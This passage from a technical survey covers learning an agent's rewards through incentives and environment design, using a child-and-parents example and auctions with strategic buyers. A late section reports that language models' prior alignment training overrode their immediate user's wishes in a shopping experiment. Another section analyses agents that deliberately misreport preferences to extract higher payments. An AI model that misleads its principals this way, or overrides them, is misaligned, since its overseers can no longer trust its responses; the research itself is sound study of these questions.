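The parents may also change their target while the routes stay the same. In the example where the child can get home by a road or through the park, the parents learned from the child's two responses that the park is worth at most 0.45 more than home and at least 1.05 more than the road. Suppose they decide that they don't mind the park after all, as long as the child then comes home. They can offer 0.5 for each step at home and nothing for the road, which works for every reward function that fits the evidence. If the evidence had not been enough, they could have kept the old constraints and continued the loop. When only the target changes, the parents can learn whatever else they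 need by making more offers, except for what the budget prevents them from learning.

### Changing where actions lead

The principal may be able to change the agent's transitions as well as its rewards. Zhang and Parkes leave the powers and limits of such "levers" to future work and warn that finding the environments that induce a given policy may take a lot of computation.

Changing transition probabilities can produce behaviour that adding rewards to states cannot. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) consider a grid of four cells in which the learner should go from the lower-left cell to the lower-right one through the two upper cells. To keep the learner moving, the rewards would have to rise along this path. The lower-right cell would then be worth more than the upper-left one, so the learner would go straight across. Their teacher instead changes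 how likely each move is to succeed, and the learner takes the longer path. The teacher already knows the learner's rewards, so it does not have to infer them.

Amin and Singh learn the agent's rewards by changing its transitions. Their observer never pays the agent, but it can choose any transitions. It first looks for the states with the largest and smallest rewards by pairing the states and letting the agent either stay in its state or swap to the partner, which halves the list of candidates with each experiment. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and taking a gamble that ends for good in the worst state with probability α and in the best state otherwise. If it stays, that state is worth at least as much as the gamble's average. The observer halves the range of possible α with each experiment, in all states at once, so it needs on the order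 of log(d/ε) experiments for d states and an error of ε. For 16 states and an error of 0.01, it needs about 15 experiments.

The parents can tell Anna from Ben in one round, without paying anything, by offering a gamble. Suppose a child on the road can either stay there for good or toss a coin that sends the child to the park or home for good. Anna expects (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35 per step from the coin, so she tosses it. Ben expects −0.35, so he stays on the road. No payment for taking the direct way home could have shown the parents this difference.

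However, they cannot learn the scale of the rewards in this way. A child with rewards of 0.1 for the park and −0.03 for home makes the same choices as Anna in every environment, but needs only a tenth of the payment. Amin and Singh can treat scale as notation because they never have to pay the agent. Parents who have to pay need an offer as well as the coin. Amin and colleagues describe a machine that designs both the transitions and the added rewards, and it also finds the size of the rewards.

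| Difference between two reward functions | Can payments alone reveal it? | Can changed transitions alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant in every state | no | no |
| A positive factor | yes | no |
| A shift of only some groups of linked states, as with Anna and Ben | no | yes |
| A shaping term on the agent's moves | no | no |
| A difference in x that the budget cannot reach | no | yes, unless only the scale differs |

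The parents could also combine the two by making offers on the new route. If they know that x is 1.3, they can offer 1.95 for each step at home, halfway between 1.6 and 2.3. Anna refuses, so her p is at least 0.65, and further offers narrow it down. Together, the two routes leave only the reward for school and a constant unknown, and the known reward for the road settles the constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for their randomising agent. An observer who sees the agent's policy under two sufficiently different sets of transitions, or under two discount factors, can find the reward function up to a constant. The two settings must not share any hidden shift except a constant one, and two discount factors do not always meet this condition. On the direct way home, for example, a patient and an impatient child with Anna's rewards both come home for any offer above 1.3, so comparing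 them would not help the parents.

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) study a machine that cooperates with a partner whose goal it does not know, for example by unlocking doors in a maze. The doors it unlocks affect the partner's transitions but not the partner's rewards. The paper proves that if the machine can create any transitions, there is an environment in which a single optimal response reveals the partner's reward function up to scale and a constant. But to find that environment, the machine would generally need to know the rewards already.

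With three or more states, the result also depends on ties. If the partner strictly preferred every action it took, a small change to any one of its rewards would not change its behaviour, so the principal could not rule out that change from the partner's response. The environment must therefore make the partner exactly indifferent between actions in at least one state. For Anna, that means a gamble with a 3 in 13 chance of the park.

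### Choosing which environment to try

Few principals can change the agent's environment however they like, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must choose from a limited set of environments. For each environment, their greedy rule considers the response that would rule out the smallest volume of possible rewards, then picks the environment where that volume is largest. If some method can guarantee a given reduction in volume with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the starting volume.

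They tested an approximate version on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, in which the observer could only build walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. The observer's error was its largest mistake about the value of any square. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of many mazes and settings. Averaged over 20 simulations, the error after 25 mazes was 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of two rules that picked mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes.

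The observer's error was only 0.27 on a scale of 10 because its assumptions gave it the size of the rewards. Amin and Singh's theorem shows that it could not have learned the size without paying the agent. The observer knew that no reward exceeded 10, its rule for picking a final guess stretches the rewards until they reach that limit, and the best square was worth exactly 10. If the best square had been worth 5, the same mazes would still have led the observer to guess 10.

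Reducing the volume may waste experiments on rewards that never affect a decision. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead choose environments by regret, the expected loss compared with an agent that knew the rewards. Their machine watches a human expert and keeps probabilities for the possible reward functions. It finds the policy with the least regret in each available environment. It then asks the expert to act in the environment where this least regret is greatest.

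Suppose the machine thinks Anna and Ben equally likely. If the choice is between going straight to the park and going straight home, it loses nothing, because the park is right for both. With the coin toss on the road, any action is wrong for one of them, which would lose it 0.35 a step, so its expected loss is 0.175. No other odds for the gamble would give a larger expected loss, so the rule picks the fair coin. In their maze example, an expert who always walks to the nearest of three goals reveals all three only when the machine changes the maze.

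Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once this greatest loss is 0, the average of the remaining reward functions leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in the set. The remaining ambiguity then does no harm to a machine that acts on the expert's behalf, but it can still harm a principal who has to pay the agent. If the only candidates left were Anna and a child with half of Anna's rewards, the loss would be 0 in every environment, but Anna would need 2.3 a step to come home by the road and the other child 1.15.

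## Agents that make mistakes, are partly observed or are still learning

The loop never removes an inequality, so one misleading response can cause lasting errors. A response can mislead if the child makes a mistake, the parents see only part of the policy, or the child is still learning what each place is like.

### One slip is enough

In the example of the child who makes a single choice after school, let x = 1.3 and the budget be 2. The child refuses the first offer of 1, as before. The parents then offer 1.5, which is enough, but the child forgets about it that afternoon and goes to the park. The parents record that x is at least 1.5, which excludes the true value. They offer 1.75, halfway between 1.5 and 2, and the child comes home. From then on they pay 1.75, when 1.5 would have been enough. With a budget of 1.55, the same mistake would have led straight to FAILURE, because the margin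 of 0.1 limits the parents to children with an x of at most 1.45.

A mistake in the other direction ends the loop too early. Suppose the child comes home for the first offer of 1 only because the friends who usually play in the park are away. The loop stops and keeps the offer, and the next day the child is back in the park. If the parents resume with both responses on their list, x must be at most 1 and at least 1, so they guess x = 1 and offer 1.1. The child refuses, and they report FAILURE with 0.9 of their budget unspent.

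Even rare slips matter over a whole run. A child who slips on 5% of afternoons has a 40% chance of slipping at least once in ten afternoons.

If the slips are small, the parents can loosen the inequalities. Suppose the child never makes a choice that is more than 0.3 worse than the best one. Refusing an offer of d then proves only that x is at least d − 0.3. After the mistaken refusal of 1.5, the parents know that x is at least 1.2, which does not rule out the true value. But each offer must now exceed the guess by 0.4 instead of 0.1, so a budget of 2 covers only children with an x of at most 1.6. This gives some support to Zhang and Parkes's view that mild violations of their assumptions do little harm, although their loop has no such allowance and the parents would have to know how large the slips can be. No fixed allowance covers a child who forgets the offer altogether, because the resulting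 loss can be any size.

### Choices as probabilities

The usual alternative is to assume that the agent chooses better options more often but not always. In the child's case, the probability of going home under an offer of d is

P(home) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(d − x))).

The number k measures how consistent the child is. If k is 0, the child picks either option with equal probability, whatever the offer. If k is very large, the child behaves like the perfect planner of the earlier sections. Economists call this rule quantal response.

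No single response now rules out any value of x. The parents start with a probability for each possible x. After each response, they multiply each probability by the chance that a child with that x would have responded that way, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose they know that k is 10 and consider three values of x equally likely. The child makes the same slip as before, and the parents then repeat the offer of 1.5.

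| Child's response | x = 0.9 | x = 1.3 | x = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| refuses 1 | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| refuses 1.5 (the slip) | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| accepts 1.5 | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| accepts 1.5 again | 1% | 87% | 12% |

After the slip, the true value still has a probability of 11%, and two acceptances are enough to make it the most probable value. The loop with hard constraints would never have repeated the offer.

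Noise in the child's choices also changes what an offer can achieve. With k = 2, an offer of 1.5 brings the child home on 60% of afternoons, and offering the whole budget of 2 raises this to 80%. The parents would need to offer 2.4 to reach 90%. They can no longer stop once the child follows the target policy, and have to decide how often the child must follow it.

### How noise can help

Suppose x is 1.3 and k is 2, and the parents know neither value. They offer 0.3 for many afternoons, and the child comes home on 11.9% of them. They then offer 1.0 for many afternoons, and the child comes home on 35.4%. A perfectly consistent child would refuse both offers every time, and the parents would learn only that x is at least 1.

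The log odds of going home, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal k(d − x). They are −2.0 when the offer d is 0.3 and −0.6 when it is 1.0. Raising the offer by 0.7 therefore raises the log odds by 1.4, so k is 2. Since k(0.3 − x) is −2.0, x is 1.3. The parents have found x exactly without making an offer that the child prefers to the park.

The parents still need to make offers. Without any, this child would go home on 7% of afternoons, from which the parents could infer only that k times x is 2.6. A child with half the x and twice the consistency k would go home equally often. So here too, a passive observer can't determine the scale of the rewards, because they can't separate it from the child's consistency.

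In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it, as shoppers respond to a platform's prices. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who wants to learn the payoffs of a follower who is not perfectly rational. They prove that if the leader could see the exact probabilities of the follower's responses, it would need to try only as many strategies as it has actions, however many actions the follower has. Earlier work had found that with perfectly rational followers, the number of trials can grow exponentially in the worst case.

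A follower's mistakes help the leader because their frequency shows how much worse the rejected options are. In one of their examples, one action always gives the follower a payoff of 0.9 and the other always gives 1. A rational follower never takes the worse action, so the leader can't tell whether its payoff is 0.9 or 0. Experiments with people have put the consistency number at about 7.6 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. A follower with that number would take the worse action about 32% of the time. Across the experiments that Wu and colleagues cite, the number lies between 4 and 16. In the child's case, where values without an offer run from −1 to 1, this range corresponds to a k between 2 and 8.

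Noise also removes the obstacle that ties created for a principal facing a series of unknown agents, where no method could avoid a loss proportional to the number of rounds T. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* shows that if the agents' choices vary smoothly with the offer, the principal can hold the total loss to the order of T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the average loss per round then falls to a tenth after 1,000 rounds. A slightly wrong offer now leads to a slightly worse response instead of a completely different one, so the principal does not have to find the exact amount.

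### How many observations it takes

The rates of 0.119 and 0.354 are exact probabilities, but parents would have to estimate them by counting. To find x with a standard error of 0.05, they would need about 1,070 afternoons at each of the two offers. If they instead chose offers of 0.6 and 2.0, on either side of x, they would need about 315 afternoons at each. Those 630 or so afternoons would still take more than three school years, by which time the child's tastes will have changed. With a perfectly consistent child, the parents would need five rounds to narrow x to an interval of less than 0.1.

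The general formula of Wu and colleagues has the same features. When the leader sees single choices instead of probabilities, the number of trials it needs is of the order of

m log(mn/δ)/(ρε²),

where m and n are the numbers of actions of the leader and the follower, ε is the error it tolerates (scaled by the follower's consistency), δ is the chance of missing that error, and ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action it takes at all. Halving the error quadruples the number of trials.

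The probability ρ shrinks as the follower becomes more rational. A child with k = 20 and x = 1.3 would come home for an offer of 1.0 about once in 400 afternoons, so a month of watching would almost certainly show only refusals. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues replace any strategy that nearly always gets the same response with a random variation on it. This improved the estimates for fairly rational followers, but helped less as followers approached perfect rationality. They tested the method only on games they generated themselves, with up to ten million trials. For a very consistent agent, halving an interval with hard constraints works better.

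The principal can reduce the number of trials by choosing its offers well. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader chooses the action with the most Fisher information, a measure of how sharply a response distinguishes nearby values of an unknown number. For the child with a known k, an afternoon's information about x is k²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of going home. This is greatest when P is one half, so the parents should offer their current best estimate of x. When k is 2, an afternoon without an offer gives about a quarter as much information. After each response, the leader re-estimates the follower's parameters as the values that make all the responses so far most likely. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but treat the follower's consistency as known.

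If k is also unknown, the parents learn too little by repeating one offer. If they always offered 1.5, they would see the child come home on 60% of afternoons, which fits both x = 1.3 with k = 2 and x = 1.4 with k = 4. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), the principal alternates between offers meant to probe the agents and offers that are best under its current estimates. The principal's estimator uses only the informative responses.

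### Seeing only part of the policy

A principal may not observe the agent's whole policy. A parent, for example, usually sees only where the child went. Zhang and colleagues extended policy teaching to such partial observations and to partial target policies, which prescribe actions in only some of the states.

What a single path proves follows from the definition of an optimal policy. The path the agent took must be worth at least as much to it as any other plan from the same starting point. If m lists the discounted visits to each state along the observed path, and m′ lists those under some other plan, then

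m · (R + Δ̂) ≥ m′ · (R + Δ̂).

This constraint is linear in R, so it fits into the loop like the others. There are too many plans to list, but the principal can compute the best plan for its current guess of R. If that plan beats the observed path, the principal adds the inequality for it. Otherwise, the guess is consistent with what the principal saw.

The principal learns less from seeing only the agent's path than from seeing its full policy. In the example with a road and a park, the parents knew from the child's full policy that a child already in the park would leave it, so the park was worth at most 0.45 more than home. If they see only the walk along the road, they don't learn whether the child would leave the park. Together with the child's response to the first offer, the path shows only that the park is worth at most 1.05 more than home. Parents who later decided that a stop at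 the park was fine would have to offer more than 1.05 for each step at home, instead of 0.5, to be sure the offer worked.

A partial target can make teaching easier. If the parents care only about the walk from school, and not about whether a child already in the park would leave it, they can put the whole budget of 2.1 on the road and offer nothing for home. The child with rewards of 0.8 for the park, 0.5 for home and −0.6 for the road then gets 2.0 by taking the road, 1.6 by staying in the park and 1.3 by walking through the park to home. If this offer does not persuade a child to take the road, no other division of the budget would, so the parents do not have to learn how to divide it. However, if a friend drags this child to the park one day, the child will stay there.

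With more states, a partial target can undermine the centroid rule, as accepting any of several policies does. If the principal leaves ten states free and the agent has five actions in each, about 9.8 million full policies count as success. The principal can fix the actions in the free states and still use its linear program, but it may then miss offers that work only with different actions in those states.

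### Agents that learn by trial

An agent that learns from experience responds to an offer gradually, so the principal may record a response that the agent is about to abandon. Suppose the child ignores announcements and judges each place by past visits. The park has been worth 0.8 and home −0.5. When the parents offer 1.5, home becomes worth 1.0, but the child learns this only by going there. If each visit moves the child's estimate of home's value a fifth of the way towards 1.0, the child needs ten visits before home looks better than the park. If the child tries home on one afternoon in ten, that takes about 100 afternoons.

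Parents who decide after two weeks will record a refusal and conclude that x is at least 1.5. Repeating the two-week trial does not correct this error the way it corrected random slips, because the child refuses for the same reason each time. A larger offer shortens the wait. With an offer of 2, the child needs five visits, or about 50 afternoons.

A principal that knows how well the agent learns can still draw safe conclusions about its reward. A learner is called no-regret if its average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, falls to zero over time. Suppose the child's total loss over T afternoons is at most 2√T. If the parents offer 1.5 every afternoon for 100 afternoons and the child always stays in the park, the child has lost at most 20 in total, or 0.2 per afternoon, so x is at least 1.3. The allowance for mistakes is 2/√T per afternoon, so the parents can bound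 x more tightly if the child keeps staying over a longer period.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what a passive observer can infer from a learner. If the learner is no-regret, the observer can do about as well as the learner by predicting that the learner's last action is the best one. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to find the sizes of the rewards, since for every method there is a no-regret learner on which the method's total error grows in proportion to time. If the learner makes noisy choices that settle around its true rewards, the observer can recover the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, provided the observer knows the learner's consistency and the sum of the rewards. A principal needs to know the sizes of the rewards, so with a no-regret learner it has to find them by varying the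 offer.

Past payoffs can also affect how a learner responds to a new offer. Some no-regret methods compare the total payoff of each action over the whole history. After 100 afternoons without an offer, the park leads home by a total of 130. An offer of 1.5 reduces that lead by only 0.2 an afternoon, so a child who compared totals would take 650 afternoons to change. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) argue that people with limited memory rely more on recent experience, so they consider agents whose next policy depends only on their current policy and rewards.

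An agent may also be wrong about where its actions lead. Suppose the child has a reward of 0.8 for the park and −0.5 for home, and wrongly believes that the way home takes an extra step with no reward. The child then wants 2.1 for each step at home instead of 1.3 and refuses even the parents' whole budget of 2, so the parents wrongly conclude that x is at least 2. Explaining the route would work better than paying more. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies the case where the principal knows the true transitions and the agent plans with a mistaken model. The principal assigns probabilities to a set of candidate models, updates them after each contract, and computes the cheapest payments for its current estimate.

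### Steering a learner

Huang and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the principal, which they call a mediator, knows the agents' rewards but not how they learn. It has a list of possible learning rules, one of which is correct, and only one run with the real agents, whom it cannot reset. Before that run, it simulates every rule on the list to find a strategy that does well on average, counting both how close the agents end up to the target and how much it pays them. The strategy depends on everything the agents have done so far, so the mediator can choose payments that help reveal which rule they follow and then adapt. It tracks a probability for each rule if the list is short, and otherwise explores first and then uses what it has found.

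Their opening example shows how incentives can cost less when agents are learning. Two players each choose between hunting and gathering. If both hunt, each gets 5, and if both gather, each gets 2. A player who hunts alone gets 0, and one who gathers alone gets 4. Hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts more than two thirds of the time, so players who start out gathering will keep gathering. A bonus of just over 2 for hunting gets them to start hunting, and once both hunt often enough the mediator can stop paying.

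The child's parents cannot stop paying, because the child prefers the park whatever anybody else does. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with very large populations of similar agents, also concludes that payments cannot fall to zero if the desired behaviour is not stable under the agents' own rewards. Its mediator does not know those rewards, but estimates them from noisy samples of the rewards, not from behaviour alone.

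If the parents know neither the child's preference nor how fast the child learns, they can't be sure why the child has refused 1.5 for two weeks. It might be that x is 1.3 and the child learns slowly, or that x is 1.6 and the child has already decided. The parents would have to keep a joint probability distribution over both unknowns. Waiting longer would distinguish the two cases, since only the slow learner would eventually come home.

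Yang, Shi and Shen (2023), in *Teaching Reinforcement Learning Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, treat the learner as part of the principal's environment, so the principal does not need a model of it. The principal's state includes the learner's history, its actions are changes to the learner's reward, and its own reward is what it gains from the learner's behaviour minus the cost of the changes. Any reinforcement learning method can then train the principal. The principal teaches one learner after another, and they prove that its average loss per learner, compared with the best teaching strategy, tends to zero as the number of learners grows. The history has too many possible values to use directly, so in practice the principal sees a summary, such as how often the learner has tried each option and the average reward it received.

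### Tests on trained AI systems

Yang and colleagues tested their principal on simulated reinforcement learners. In the first experiment, the learner chose among five options with random payoffs, and the principal could add 1 to the reward, subtract 1 or leave it alone without the learner knowing. The trained principal was compared with three fixed rules that, unlike it, were given the principal's best option from the start. After subtracting costs, the trained principal averaged 45.5 over nine combinations of cost and starting preferences, against 40.6 for the best fixed rule. It came first in only two of the nine, but each fixed rule scored zero or below in some settings. In a second experiment, the learner looked for a path across a grid, and the trained principal led it to a more valuable goal than the one it had been seeking.

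Unlike the parents, this principal sees the learner's rewards, can lower them, changes them secretly, and has a long series of learners to practise on.

Language models appear mainly in work on contracts. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an agent decides which of two models to use for a task and how much effort to spend, and the principal pays it a share of the result. One experiment used versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters on mathematics problems. The principal chose among 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes, while the agent's trained policy stayed fixed. It ended up preferring a share close to the theoretical best. The principal learned which share was best for it without inferring the agent's preferences. This is feasible when there is only one number to choose, but with ten possible payments in each of 16 states, the principal would have to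 choose among 10^16 offers.

Other experiments test whether language models respond to incentives at all. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that models in an online shopping task made different choices depending on who knew what, and that a model's earlier alignment training could override the wishes of its immediate user. The paper also reviews a 2025 experiment in which models acting as principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought behaviour closer to the theoretical predictions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much an agent's policy changes with its contract, instead of assuming that it makes the best response. In the child example, this tests whether k is above 0. If it isn't, the child responds the same way to every offer, and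 parents who assume the child is rational will wrongly conclude that it loves the park.

No published experiment seems to have run Zhang and Parkes's loop, or a noisy version of it, on a trained reinforcement learner or language model whose rewards the principal has to infer from its responses to offers. Counting responses would be much easier with a language model than with a child, since an experimenter can make the model the same offer hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation with no memory of the others. It would be harder to check whether a payment described in a prompt adds to the model's existing preferences in the way that Δ adds to R.

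## Agents that anticipate future offers

In the previous section, the child refused good offers by mistake or because it took time to learn what home was worth. A child can also refuse a good offer on purpose. In the one-choice example, the parents answer every refusal with a higher offer, so a child who notices this has a reason to stay in the park even when the current offer is good enough.

### Holding out for more

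Let x be 1.3, the budget 2 and the margin 0.1. The child has refused 1, and the parents now offer 1.5. Coming home for 1.5 is worth 0.2 more per round to the child than the park. If the child accepts, the parents stop searching and pay 1.5 in every later round. If the child refuses, they conclude that x is at least 1.5 and offer 1.75, which would be worth 0.45 more per round than the park.

Let β be the child's discount factor from one round to the next. (This is not the slack that β stood for earlier, and γ still applies to the steps within a round.) Accepting now is worth 0.2 + 0.2β + 0.2β² + ... = 0.2/(1 − β), while refusing once and then accepting is worth 0.45β/(1 − β). Refusing once is therefore better when 0.45β > 0.2, or when β is above about 0.44, which includes a child who cares half as much about the next round as about this one.

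A more patient child keeps refusing for longer. If the child refuses 1.75, the parents offer 1.875, and if the child refuses that, they offer 2, their whole budget. If the child refuses 2 as well, the parents report FAILURE and stop making offers.

| Child's β | Offer the child accepts | Round | Parents conclude that x lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.44 | 1.5 | 2 | [1, 1.5] |
| 0.44 to 0.78 | 1.75 | 3 | [1.5, 1.75] |
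| 0.78 to 0.82 | 1.875 | 4 | [1.75, 1.875] |
| above 0.82 | 2 | 5 | [1.875, 2] |

Only the conclusion in the top row is true.

### Why a patient agent still ends up at the target

In a footnote to their workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes concede that a forward-looking agent may misrepresent its preferences. They add that a simple teaching rule can still teach the desired policy if the agent is patient enough and the policy is "teachable", meaning that the principal's limited incentives can achieve it. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* explains why by treating the interaction as a repeated game. It assumes that the principal cares only about whether the agent makes the target decision, not about what this costs, and that the agent prefers any change the principal might make to no change. Such an agent may try to influence the next offer, but it does not want the principal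 to give up, because the offers would then end.

The loop still ends if the agent lies, because a dishonest refusal rules out guesses just as an honest one does. The child has to come home at some point or lose the offers. In the table, a very patient child accepts only the last offer.

Although even an impatient child would accept that last offer, patience matters when the agent can profit from an offer without following the target policy. For example, the child who can get home by the road or through the park has rewards of 0.8 for the park, 0.5 for home and −0.6 for the road. When the parents offered 1.05 for the road and 1.05 for each step at home, the child walked home through the park. Counted from the first step after school, that route is worth 2.35 to the child under the offer, compared with 2.0 for the road and 1.6 for staying in the park, the child's best option without offers.

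Suppose the parents announce that they will withdraw the offer for good the first time the child does not take the road. The child can gain 0.75 once by going through the park, or 0.4 in every round by taking the road, for a discounted total of 0.4/(1 − β). Taking the road is better if β is above about 0.47. A myopic child refuses this division of the money, but a patient child accepts it, so with a patient child the parents do not have to find out how to divide it.

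They do have to keep the threat in place, because in the original loop a forward-looking child could take the road once, see that the offer was now permanent, and walk through the park from the next day on.

Patience does not help if the budget is too small to induce the target policy. In the one-choice example with x = 1.3 and a budget of 1.2, coming home leaves the child at least 0.1 worse off in every round than having no offers.

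### What the argument leaves unsecured

The argument guarantees the desired behaviour but not a low price. A principal that does not care about cost is indifferent between offering 2 and offering 1.5, but parents would rather pay 1.5. They also cannot easily lower the offer later. If they are paying 2 and try 1.75, a child who expects a refusal to bring back the 2 does better by refusing when 0.7β > 0.45, or β > 0.64.

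The parents' inferences are also unreliable. A child with x = 1.3 who holds out for 2 behaves exactly like a myopic child with x = 1.9, so the parents cannot detect the deception from the record of offers and responses. Their false estimate can lead them to overpay when the child's choices change. Suppose roadworks add a step to the way home, as in the example with Anna and Ben. This child, whose rewards are 0.8 for the park and −0.5 for home, now needs a little over 2.1 for each step at home. Parents who believe that x lies between 1.875 and 2 calculate that they may need to pay up to 3. If they offer just over 3, they spend about 1.5 in discounted terms when 1.05 would have been enough.

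FAILURE also loses its meaning with a strategic child, because it may show only that the child misjudged when to stop refusing. Parents who suspect this have a reason to start again, and a child who expects them to do so has no reason to fear FAILURE. The argument therefore works only if the principal actually gives up, even though giving up is against its interest.

The child must also know roughly how high the offers will go. If the budget were 1.55, refusing 1.5 would lead directly to FAILURE, and the child would lose 0.2 in every later round. A child who thinks that a higher offer will follow with probability q refuses 1.5 only if 0.45βq is more than 0.2. With β = 0.9, q must be at least about 0.49. Parents can therefore discourage holding out by keeping their budget secret, though a child with several siblings may know it anyway.

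The assumption that the agent prefers any change to none is reasonable for payments, since the child can ignore an offer and lose nothing, but it can fail for other changes to the environment. If the parents try having the park close after one step, the child gets less than before and would rather they gave up. A patient child then has an incentive to act in whatever way makes the parents run out of guesses soonest.

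### Sellers and buyers who wait

Auction researchers have studied the same problem with payoffs in money for both sides. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a website that sells advertising space, where often only one bidder is interested. In each round the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller does not know how much the buyer values the space. It announces its pricing rule in advance, and the buyer chooses the best response to the whole rule.

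The child refuses in order to raise the payment, just as the buyer refuses in order to lower the price. The two problems are the same if the child's return is worth a fixed amount to the parents. If that amount is 2, parents who offer 1.5 keep 0.5, which is in effect the price. The highest price the child would accept is 0.7, because an offer of 2 would leave the child 0.7 better off than in the park.

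A standard learning algorithm does badly here. If the buyer accepts only prices below some tiny amount, the algorithm learns to charge less than that, and Amin and colleagues point out that a better algorithm learns this sooner. The algorithm still does well by its usual measure, because no higher fixed price would have sold anything to this buyer. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) gives an example in which a buyer who lies just once can bring the price below half of what the space is worth to her. Halving the interval exposes the parents to the same trick, since a single refusal of 1.5 permanently rules out every lower offer.

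Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the revenue the seller loses compared with charging a truthful buyer the best fixed price. For a buyer whose value never changes, they propose a very simple rule. The seller starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal, and never raises it. Over 10,000 rounds the right fraction is about 1%. Waiting for a cut that small is hardly worth the lost purchase, unless the buyer is very patient. They prove that a buyer who starts accepting never stops, and that the total loss is at most of the order of

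T_β √T, where T_β = 1/(1 − β) over a long run.

T is the number of rounds, and T_β, the buyer's horizon, is roughly the number of rounds the buyer cares about. The seller does not need to know β. For a buyer with β = 0.85 and a value of half the highest price, the exact bound is 28% of what a truthful buyer would have paid over 10,000 rounds, and 2.8% over a million.

The parents can copy this rule by raising their offer in small steps of s, with a margin small enough to allow such steps. The child accepts an offer d once the gain d − x is at least βs/(1 − β), because waiting for the next step is then not worth it. The table shows what happens when x is 1.3 and the child stays in the park if indifferent.

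| Parents' rule | Myopic child accepts | Child with β = 0.85 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| halve the interval | 1.5, in round 2 | 2, in round 5 |
| raise the offer by 0.1 | 1.4, in round 14 | 1.9, in round 19 |
| raise the offer by 0.05 | 1.35, in round 27 | 1.6, in round 32 |
| raise the offer by 0.01 | 1.31, in round 131 | 1.36, in round 136 |

With steps of 0.01 the parents pay almost the lowest price, but they wait 135 rounds for the child to come home.

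If the buyer does not discount future rounds, no pricing rule can keep the seller's loss from growing in proportion to time. Amin and colleagues prove that, with values between 0 and 1, for every rule there is some buyer against whom the seller loses at least T_β/12. When β is 1, T_β equals T, so the loss is at least 1/12 per round on average. Parents whose child's return is worth 2 to them would therefore lose at least a sixth of a unit per round on average with some child.

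The proof reduces the series of rounds to a single sale. Under any pricing rule the seller announces, each way the buyer can respond gives her some discounted average of purchases and prices. The rule is therefore a menu from which she picks whatever suits her true value, and the seller could have offered the same menu once, without learning anything. In a single sale, no menu does well for every value the buyer might have. A seller who picks prices at random, regardless of the buyer's answers, gets truthful answers because lying changes nothing, and soon has a good estimate of her value. But once the seller uses that estimate to set prices, a buyer who does not discount future rounds can change her answers to remove the seller's advantage.

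When the buyer does discount the future, sellers can keep their loss well below √T. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the best possible loss for a fixed hidden value is on the order of log log T, and earlier work had found algorithms that achieve it. Going from a thousand rounds to a million raises log log T by only about a third. Here too, the buyer discounts and the seller does not. That assumption is reasonable for advertising, where an impression loses its value soon after a product launch, but less obviously so for two parties who expect to deal with each other for years.

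Buyers also behave this way in practice. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found evidence that buyers bid strategically in search-advertising auctions and that this lowered revenue.

### Reacting slowly

A principal can remove most of the reward for lying by delaying its reaction. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. The agent knows the principal's learning rule, discounts the future by a factor β below 1, and has payoffs between 0 and 1 in each round. If the principal uses only responses that are at least D rounds old, a lie can affect the agent's payoffs only from D rounds later. All of those payoffs together are worth at most β^D/(1 − β) today. This is no more than ε if

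D = T_β ln(T_β/ε), rounded up.

The agent then never gives up more than ε in a round to gain more in later rounds. Its responses are almost honest, so the principal only needs a method that tolerates errors of size ε. With ε = 0.1, the delay is 28 rounds for β = 0.85 and 691 rounds for β = 0.99.

The parents can use a shorter delay if they also make the child lose more by lying. Suppose each offer stands for n afternoons, and they raise it only if the child has stayed in the park on every one of them. A child with β = 0.99 from one afternoon to the next refuses 1.5 for the whole period only if 0.45 × 0.99^n is more than 0.2. This condition fails once n reaches 81, about four months of school, so the child accepts. Amin and colleagues use the same principle for buyers whose value varies from round to round. Their seller tests each price for a long stretch before using the results, so a buyer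 who lies has to miss many good purchases.

Some strategic refusals remain. With periods of 81 afternoons, a child with x = 1.45 would still refuse 1.5, because coming home for 1.5 is worth only 0.05 and waiting for 1.75 brings 0.3. So when a child refuses 1.5, the parents can conclude only that x is at least about 1.3. They can loosen the inequalities to allow for this, as they did for a child who makes small mistakes, but here they can calculate how much to loosen them if they know β.

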